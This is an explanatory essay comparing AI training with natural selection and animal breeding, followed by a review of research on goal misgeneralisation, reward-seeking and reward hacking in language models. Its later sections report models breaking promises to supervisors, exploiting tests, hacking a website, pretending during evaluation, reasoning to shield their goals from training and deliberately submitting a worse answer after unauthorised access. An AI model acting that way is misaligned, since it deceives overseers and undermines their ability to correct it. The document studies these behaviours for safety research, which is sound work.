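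A sharp left turn also requires developers' control to fail while progress speeds up. Pope compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expected none of the advances to catastrophically undermine any of the techniques. He expected training on human feedback, for example, to still work after a change in how developers balance model size and data. His main exception was research on models' internal workings, which may have to start again when the architecture changes. Mowshowitz finds this weak evidence because Soares's claim concerns much more capable systems than any in the comparison.

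Soares said that passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but he didn't specify the thresholds. Shapira, who largely shares his pessimism, told Byrnes that he had changed his view slightly because agents that do a long task and then stop had proved easier to build than he expected.

### Pope's conditions inside a single model

A model also adapts internally when it reasons at length or learns from its prompt, and it does so many times before training next changes its weights. A commenter on Pope's essay suggested that very long reasoning on hard problems now comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions.

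| Pope's condition | Brains under natural selection | Reasoning and in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| An inner learner whose objective omits the designer's aims | Met | Partly met |
| Billions of times more optimisation inside than outside | Met, with 1.2 billion updates per generation | Not met, with up to about a million tokens per attempt |
| No supervision of the inner learner | Met | Partly met |

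In-context learning is a real inner learner that nobody designed. But it has no separately written objective, and it starts from weights that already represent a great deal about human values, whereas a newborn brain has no concept of genetic fitness. A million tokens is also only about 1/1,200 of the number of learning steps Pope counts for a brain, and a token of reasoning isn't necessarily a learning step.

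Gradient descent can adjust a model according to every token of its reasoning, while natural selection can't act on the content of an animal's thoughts. But how much of the reasoning is supervised depends on the developer. If the developer scores only the final answer, the reasoning before it receives little direct guidance. An agent that works alone for days after training comes even closer to Pope's condition.

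Pope's argument omits the strongest resemblance between models and early humans. The changes gradient descent makes to a model's weights persist, but the model normally loses what it learned from a prompt when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares this to amnesia in patients who can't form new memories. These patients function from moment to moment, and rely on notebooks to carry anything into the next day.

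The experience that models discard could be the kind of reserve that Pope thought AI lacked. Its size is uncertain, but a billion sessions of 15,000 tokens would contain as many tokens as Llama 3's training set, so it could easily exceed what the models trained on. Much of it would be repetitive, though, and developers can already save transcripts and train later models on them. The reserve is probably worth having, but nothing suggests that it is a billion times larger than what training already uses.

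Byrnes doubts that saved experience would be enough. A model that trains on its own conclusions may also lock in its mistakes and build more on them. People avoid some of this by testing ideas against the world and against each other, and AI agents that run experiments could do the same.

AI agents already have ways to keep what they learn from experience that don't require changing the model's weights. Coding agents read instruction files updated in earlier sessions, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) reports that newer models use such notes better, though some still bring up irrelevant ones. Microsoft Research has built EvoLib, which extracts reusable lessons from an agent's experience and refines them as the agent gains more.

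Other researchers do change weights during use. In an experiment described in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it largely forgot the first when it learned the second. After researchers added layers that updated at different speeds, it retained the first almost as well as if it had learned nothing else. The model they added these layers to had 8 billion parameters, and giving every user a separately changing model would be expensive. Even so, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026.

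Better memory could change an AI agent's goals as well as its skills. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* (2026) warns that agents would learn much of what they know in situations their developers hadn't chosen, some of which might reward bad behaviour. An agent might reflect on its conflicting aims and settle on a simpler one, which could spread to other copies through a shared memory. Written memories would at least let people read what an agent had learned and delete parts of it, whereas changes to its weights would be much harder to inspect.

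## Selective breeding as an alternative comparison

Selective breeding has an overseer who can find and correct an unwanted goal, which natural selection lacked. A breeder picks a trait, watches which animals show it, decides which reproduce, and can change the selection rule in the next generation. Developers likewise choose a model's training data and rewards, test the result and try again. Some writers therefore think dogs are a better guide to trained AI systems than humans who evolved as hunter-gatherers and now live in modern cities.

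### The case for the comparison

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, is the best-known advocate of this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says that people could probably breed friendly, docile animals somewhat smarter than humans. He has likewise argued that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely stay friendly and corrigible across the whole present range of human behaviour. He thinks the method might keep working until abilities were far beyond today's if the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran each later round of breeding.

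His argument relies on docility being much simpler than devotion to one precise goal, so a breeder has less to get right. It also relies on each generation being only a little cleverer than the one judging it, so the overseer never has to judge a vastly superior mind. And developers can deliberately train on cases where the intended goal and competing goals would lead to different actions, which natural selection never does.

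Other supporters point to dogs, which people bred to behave well around people. These supporters would judge the result by how dogs treat people, rather than by whether dogs want to spread their genes. Most breeds do well by that standard, and the dangerous ones are mostly those that people bred for aggression. Supporters expect gradient descent to do better, because it doesn't wait for lucky mutations and because a language model, unlike a dog's genome, can represent an idea such as "what people want from a companion". They concede that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, since it could replace its owners with ones it liked more.

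Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competing AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction), so the selfish ones will win. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions but has produced many meek animals, because breeders choose which traits spread. They call AI systems domesticated as long as people control which ones get copied and developed. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since an army could select them for killing. Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fears about feral systems, meaning ones that copy themselves without supervision.

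### Tame foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. *Early Canid Domestication*, by his colleague Trut (1999), reports that the team started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team graded the foxes. Those in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class tolerated handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. In later years, the team let only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. The team didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from their genes.

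By the sixth generation the team had to add a class above the top one, for "elite" foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The first figure below comes from the team's later account in Scientific American, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and the others come from Trut.

| Generation | Elite foxes (%) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 20 | 35 |
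| 30 to 35 | 70 to 80 |

The one-trait version of Lande's equation gives a rough idea of how fast this should have happened:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$R$ is the change per generation, $h^2$ is the heritable share of the variation, and $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. Trut's team estimated that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. Parents chosen by the later rule would be about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than average, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the rise from 2% to 18% in four generations was a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations per generation. Progress then slowed, possibly because the team regularly brought in ordinary farm foxes to prevent inbreeding. Even a gain of 0.3 is about three times the rate that Kopp and Matuszewski considered sustainable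 for a population tracking a changing environment.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding them since the late 1800s. Some of those foxes were already unusually friendly, and a 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter holding one in his arms. Belyaev also preferred exceptionally calm founders. The experiment is often described as turning wild animals into pets within ten generations, but Lord and colleagues conclude that his team was selecting from variation that already existed, which would explain the speed.

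Kukekova (2012) agrees about the Canadian origin but stresses that most farm foxes stayed fearful and aggressive through a century of captivity, until someone selected them for behaviour. These accounts are compatible because the founders carried some of the genes for tameness, and selection combined those genes to produce foxes far friendlier than ordinary farm foxes.

The dispute casts more doubt on Belyaev's other conclusion, that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats. Lord and colleagues report white patches in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, but floppy ears in only 0.23% and 0.17%. Patchy coats had already appeared on the Canadian farms, and chance alone could have made them more common in such a small population. The foxes are therefore good evidence that selection can change a behaviour, although they are poor evidence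 of which other traits will change with it.

The starting animals matter too. When the same institute tried to domesticate wild river otters, only 8 of the 50 it had caught contributed to the next generation, according to Trut. Lord and colleagues report that the project was later abandoned.

The tame foxes were friendly to people but not gentle in general. Trut describes pups that snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for a handler's attention. The tests had scored friendliness to people, so a pup didn't lower its score by driving its rivals away from the experimenter.

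### Hens that share a cage

Aggression is a problem for egg farmers because hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. He housed the daughters of each father together in a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole according to how well it survived and laid.

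Between the second and sixth generations, yearly deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%, close to the rate among unselected hens that lived alone. Most of this drop had come by the third generation. Average survival during the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Hens also laid more often while alive, but most of the extra eggs came from longer survival.

Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce egg production, as a simple model shows. Suppose nine hens share a cage, and each lays 200 eggs a year if left alone. A bully lays 10 more by taking extra food, but each of her eight cage mates lays 5 fewer.

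| Bullies in the cage | Eggs per bully | Eggs per peaceful hen | Cage total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 210 | 195 | 1,770 |
| 5 | 190 | 175 | 1,650 |
| 9 | 170 | – | 1,530 |

In every mixed cage, a bully lays 15 more eggs than a peaceful hen, so a breeder who picks the best layers will pick bullies until every hen is a bully and lays 170 eggs. Being a bully adds 10 eggs to a hen's own total but takes 40 from her cagemates, so a breeder who picks the best cages will favour peaceful hens. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, a review, calls an animal's influence on others its associative effect.

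Housing families together made the cage score more informative. Sisters share many genes, so some cages held mostly peaceful hens and others mostly aggressive ones. If Muir had mixed the families at random, most cages would have contained some of each, and their scores would have differed less.

Muir's paper compares a line bred from the best cages with unselected control hens. People sometimes retell the experiment as if it also included a line bred from the best individual hens. The closest thing to that comparison is in a companion paper with the same main title, in which Craig and Muir (1996) compared the group-selected hens with unselected hens and a commercial strain. Hens from each stock, with untrimmed beaks, lived either alone or twelve to a cage. In the twelve-hen cages, the commercial hens had the most deaths and the group-selected hens the fewest. This fits the model, because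 commercial breeders had relied heavily on the records of individual hens, but the strains also differed in ancestry.

Other species provide cleaner comparisons. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, another review, describes an experiment in which selecting whole groups of flour beetles could make populations larger or smaller, while selecting individual beetles had no effect. In thale cress, a small plant, leaf area also responded to selection of groups but not of individuals.

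A developer who trains several AI agents to work together has the same choice between scoring individuals and scoring the group. If the developer rewards each agent for its own results, an agent can gain by claiming another's work or taking its computing time. Rewarding the whole team removes that incentive but makes it harder to tell which agent helped. The team score also leaves out harm to anyone outside the team. A breeder can likewise get reward hacking from an accurate egg count if the eggs are counted for the wrong unit.

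### When the animal is cleverer than the breeder

Defenders of the original argument reply that selection can shape only what the selector notices. Tigers are orange because the deer they hunt can't tell orange from green. Deer are therefore wrong about what tigers look like, and developers might be just as wrong about traits their tests don't detect. Breeders also start with a familiar animal that varies within known limits, whereas nobody knows the limits for a neural network. Even with this advantage, breeders produced bulldogs and pugs with breathing problems.

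The tiger example is a fair warning, but the pug example is a weaker one. Breeders could hear that pugs struggled to breathe and kept breeding for flat faces anyway, so the problem was their priorities. The comparison with breeding also understates a developer's control, since pretraining gives far more detailed feedback than a breeder's grades. Selective breeding couldn't produce a dog that speaks English, for example. Networks also tend to learn simple rules that fit their data, which makes the outcome less arbitrary than the number of possible networks would suggest. But the simplest rule may still be the wrong one, as with the agent that learned to head for red things instead of doors.

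The foxes partly support the objection that breeders only strengthen traits that already exist. Selection worked on farm foxes with some friendly ancestors, while few wild otters would breed. A pretrained language model is more like the foxes than the otters. It has learned from a great deal of text in which people are helpful and honest, so later training can strengthen conduct that the model already produces. It has also learned from text in which people lie and scheme, and a poorly chosen reward could strengthen that conduct instead.

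The most serious objection is that a model may be intelligent enough to understand its tests and behave well only while it is being tested. A fox that disliked people couldn't work out that it should wag its tail until it had a chance to escape. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is nearly circular, because a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, who expects selection to build up selfishness gradually, but it doesn't help much in general. A system could pick up almost any unwanted goal by accident and would then have a reason to protect it from further training.

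Tests that catch even a few pretenders would help. If they removed 5% of the pretenders in each generation before breeding, true friendliness would spread about as fast as the gene variant with the 5% advantage. If they caught none, selection would never change the proportions. But a pretender who is never caught does exactly as well as a friendly animal. Tests therefore favour better pretending as strongly as friendliness, and the result depends on which arises more easily. We can't learn which from the fox and hen experiments, because neither animal could pretend in this way.

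Breeders also can't test an animal in a situation that has never occurred. Some of the tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, and Trut reports that all of them eventually came back. She adds that they probably couldn't have survived in the wild, so their return may show dependence more than attachment. An AI system that controlled factories and laboratories wouldn't depend on people in this way.

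This reply works against anyone who uses dogs or foxes to predict how a superintelligent system would behave. It doesn't show that training will fail, and it hardly applies to models weaker than their overseers, which developers can test much as Belyaev's team tested foxes. Christiano's proposal is meant to keep such testing possible for stronger systems by making each overseer almost as clever as the system it judges. This works only if mistakes are rare or correctable. If each round had a 1% chance of producing an overseer with a hidden flaw, the chance of completing fifty rounds without one would be only about 60%. The odds would be much better if later overseers could find and repair earlier flaws, but an overseer trying to preserve its flaw would have a strong incentive to pass it on.

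## The goals that gradient-trained models have been found to learn

The fox and hen experiments couldn't show whether selection favours real friendliness or a convincing imitation of it. Researchers can investigate this more directly in neural networks, because they can repeat a training run, move the object that a network learned to reach, or change the information a language model has about who is judging it.

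The evolutionary story predicts that a trained system will pursue a proxy that later diverges from its training objective, as human drives diverged from genetic fitness. A system could instead pursue its score, which people have never done with fitness, or do roughly what its trainers wanted. These two outcomes differ because the score only approximates what the trainers wanted. Human evolution has no equivalent gap, because genetic fitness doesn't stand in for anyone's intentions.

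### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

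They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but scores badly because it appears to pursue something else. To distinguish this from a simple loss of ability, they compare two explanations of a path through a level, one in which an agent is heading for some goal and one in which it is following a mechanical rule. In a small grid world, the goal explanation had a probability of 99.99% for a path to where the goal used to be, and 6.7% for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start.

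Counting how often an agent gets the coin understates the failure, because an agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin when it passed one, and its small lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

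A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variety. It kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

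In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this an error, since training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered.

The experiment closest to human evolution used keys and chests. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, much as people with plenty to eat still seek out sweetness.

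These agents don't necessarily have a single goal. The training method uses one part of the network, the actor, to choose moves and another, the critic, to estimate future reward. In CoinRun the critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor's behavior therefore differed from what the critic valued, and neither matched the designers' goal of reaching the coin. Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures could have had the same mismatch between what they did and what they judged to be good.

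These results fit the evolutionary prediction, and Langosco and colleagues draw the comparison with evolution themselves. But the results are weak evidence about language models, because these small networks, like animals, had no concept of a reward or a designer and so couldn't have pursued the score itself.

### Reward-seeking

Language models do have those concepts. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking is an action that scores well in a way the designers didn't intend, whereas reward-seeking is a reason for acting, in which the model works out what will score well and does that.

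A model can exploit a flawed reward without reasoning about how it is graded, and the reverse is also possible. In a well-known early example, a program playing a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might recognize that it could write code that merely passes the tests, but solve the problem properly only because it suspects a grader would catch the shortcut.

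Good behaviour therefore can't show whether a model is reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) get around this by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. They can't just describe what it rewards in the prompt, because a capable model may take the description for a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Instead, they train the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that present the new belief as fact.

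Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take two copies of a model. Train one on documents in which the grader prefers some feature $f$ and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train the second copy on documents with those preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often their work has the feature.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, defines the result as

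$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's. The comparison rules out some benign explanations. For example, if the documents had an effect only because they mentioned $f$, both copies would use $f$ more, and the gap would stay at zero.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

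| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The gap between the rates is more informative than the individual rates. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break the promise much less often, probably because all of the documents mentioned honesty. The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it was given any documents.

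The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral stakes. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly adopted whichever style they believed the grader preferred, such as double quotes over single ones. The gaps changed comparatively little during training when the documents put users in conflict with OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

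This looks like the opposite of the evolutionary prediction. People who learn about genetic fitness behave much as before, whereas the late checkpoint changed its behavior drastically when it came to believe something new about its score. But grader approval is still a proxy for what the developers wanted, so the evolutionary comparison correctly suggested that the objective and the learned goal can differ, though it was a poor guide to where they would differ.

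The definition does not specify whether a model values approval for its own sake. A model that wanted something else and sought approval only to avoid modification would show the same gap. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in some settings and not others.

It is unclear how common reward-seeking is. Meinke thinks models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues report that models from different developers reason about graders without being prompted to. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from before and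 after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind. Until someone finds the effect in several companies' training runs, "convergently" seems too strong.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Training that rewards cheating can increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed tests. When Højmark and colleagues tested this version, its grader gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model that Redwood had trained in the same way, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to exploit tests less thoroughly.

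*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which involved conditional compliance, misleading metrics, reward tampering and self-evaluation. Models trained on these games often found and exploited the loopholes without being told to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* says such behaviour emerged naturally as the models improved at their tasks.

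The greater worry is that reward hacking will spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. On their account, models learn to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Meinke gives a later example from outside the laboratory, in which models pursuing a high score hacked into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, although training had surely never rewarded them for doing so.

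Neither prediction describes this spread well. Misbehaviour on unrelated prompts wasn't a proxy for the objective during training, and it doesn't always earn a higher score. Lande's deer are a closer match. Selection for speed reduced their weight because the animals inherited the two traits together. In a language model, a tendency to cheat on coding tests may depend on some of the same internal mechanisms as a more general disregard for what people want, so that reinforcing one strengthens the other.

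If so, developers could try to break the link. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that training determines a model's motives even less than its actions, since several motives can lead to the same rewarded act. A developer might therefore preserve good motives even in an environment that rewards bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers tell the model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't go against their wishes. According to the studies that Højmark and colleagues cite, this reduces the spread of misbehaviour but doesn't eliminate it.

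### How a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, tested it on several models and training pipelines. They hope to replace arguments that have been mostly verbal.

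A single trait is enough to show how such a pressure works. Suppose a model makes many attempts at a task, a fraction $p$ of them involve some trait, and those attempts score $s$ higher on average than the rest. The program standardises the scores, as in GRPO, and their standard deviation is $\sigma$. Attempts with the trait then have an average standardised score of

$$\frac{(1-p)s}{\sigma}$$

Training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its standardised score. If $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that sets the pace of learning, each batch changes the trait's share by

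$$\Delta p=\kappa\eta\,p(1-p)\,\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

The one-gene formula for natural selection also multiplied the variance $p(1-p)$ by an advantage. Suppose attempts with the trait succeed 80% of the time, attempts without it succeed 40% of the time, and $\kappa\eta$ is 0.1. The trait gains less than a tenth of a percentage point per batch when its share is 1%, and about two points when its share is 50%. Going from 1% to 50% takes a little under 60 batches, and starting from 0.01% takes about twice as many.

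*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how a language model was developed, takes the same approach from population genetics. It predicts how a behaviour will change from its prevalence before reinforcement learning and its selective advantage under the reward. Applied to the reward $R$ itself, the rule becomes

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of reward among attempts at the same task. The score climbs while some attempts still do better than others, and stops when they all do equally well. With the constant fitted on a single run, the equation's predictions for the separate parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The Beam researchers could also predict accurately how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. That is much better than the aliens who failed to predict ice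 cream, although predicting how often a model misbehaves in familiar tests is easier than predicting what it will do with new powers.

These equations also explain how reward-seeking could spread even if it is rare at first. According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), a highly rewarded behaviour strengthens the motive behind it and weakens other motives, and this change carries over to other tasks according to how similar they are. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model of this process and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

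Suppose a model can do what the user asked, use a trick that works only in that environment, or reason about what the grader will reward. The trick and the reasoning score equally well, and each update raises their odds relative to doing what the user asked by 10%. Reinforcing the grader reasoning makes it more likely in every environment, while reinforcing the trick affects only the environment where it works.

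| | Ordinary behaviour (%) | Local trick (%) | Reward-seeking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| After 100 updates in one environment | 0.1 | 99 | 1 |
| After 5 updates in each of 20 environments | 6 | 1 | 93 |

With one environment, the trick keeps its 100-to-1 head start, but with twenty, each trick gets only five updates while reward-seeking gets a hundred. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also make reward-seeking dominate even if it was rare at first. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety.

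The result depends heavily on how much of the reinforcement in one environment carries over to the others. If only half did, reward-seeking in the example would end at 12% instead of 93%. The result also depends on ordinary behaviour scoring worse than reward-seeking, which happens mainly where the grader makes mistakes. If graders rewarded exactly what users wanted, doing what the user asked would score as well as reasoning about the grader, and it would keep its large initial lead.

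Varied training taught the CoinRun agent to chase the coin because that was the most general strategy available to an agent that could not represent its score. A language model can represent its score, so pursuing it is another general strategy, which varied training may encourage. Before anyone had the concept of a gene, the share of animals that deliberately pursued genetic fitness was zero ($p = 0$), so selection could not increase it ($\Delta p = 0$), whatever advantage the trait would have had. This can explain why people don't pursue fitness. A model trained on text about reinforcement learning starts with a nonzero probability of pursuing its score, which training can increase, so it might learn to do so.

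Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the argument to any system that pursues whatever gets it selected, including reward-seekers. Such a system has the same aim in every context, and training reinforces that aim in all of them. A schemer, which performs well only to protect some long-term goal, has to keep checking whether good performance still serves that goal. This extra reasoning might never be needed in training, so it could gradually disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. This argument about what training favours is theoretical, and a schemer's extra reasoning might be too short to matter.

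In a companion essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood judges that current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Its examples include models that write code to pass specific tests, train on the test set or play down problems in their work.

### Models that act as intended

Behaviour that developers want can also generalise beyond the areas covered in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI reports training models on realistic scenarios and rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests outside the areas they had trained on, and the gains persisted when researchers tried to push the models towards misconduct.

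In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, by training it for 100 steps with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The effect was much weaker in two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

These results count against the strong conclusion from human evolution, because the developers chose some traits, trained for them and got them in situations they hadn't trained on. CoinRun doesn't explain that, and neither does the example of the forager who likes digging even where there are no tubers. However, a reward-seeker would also do well on tests of good conduct if it recognised them as tests. Researchers could check for this by applying the contrastive method to a model with this training, giving it documents in which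 graders prefer flattery to truth. If the model stayed truthful, its honesty would depend less on what it expected a grader to reward.

The success probably owes a lot to pretraining. Evolution could not direct a brain toward the idea of gene frequency, but a pretrained model has already learned from human writing what honesty, consent and helpfulness are. Reinforcement learning only has to increase how often the model does something it can already do. The Beam report cites industry findings that most behaviours relevant to safety are in place after the model has trained on examples of good answers, before reinforcement learning begins. The report's own results only partly support this. The model before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to the model after it, but reinforcement learning could dramatically change how often a behaviour occurred.

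Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasises this starting point, and describes how behaviours that are common at first can become more common. Honest work has an advantage over rarer behaviours if a developer makes it the usual approach before reinforcement learning, but it may lose that advantage on a hard task where it usually fails and an exploit succeeds.

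Human text contains the concepts of a grader and of honesty, so pretraining makes both available as goals but doesn't determine which one a model will act on. The evidence suggests that this depends a good deal on what later training rewards. The o3 checkpoints came from a capability-focused run with no safety training, while OpenAI trained its beneficial models for good conduct.

### Models that reason about their own training

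Our ancestors could not recognise that selection was under way and change their behaviour to influence which drives their descendants inherited. But according to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that language models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect later checkpoints, which they may describe as future versions of themselves. A model might do this to protect goals that its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

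This could work for the same reason that breeders can't remove pretenders they never catch. If a model gives whatever answer it expects to score well, whether it wants to be honest or to please, $s$ is zero and training doesn't strengthen either motive relative to the other.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also points out that a model may know the consequences of an action and still give them little weight when it acts. After a long struggle with an obstacle, an agent may take a step even though it can explain what harm the step would cause.

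Models also misjudge which behaviour training rewards. OpenAI describes how a model can recognise an alignment test and then wrongly conclude that the graders want it to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, some models' reasoning about oversight had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

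A model that thinks about its graders does not always try for the highest score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
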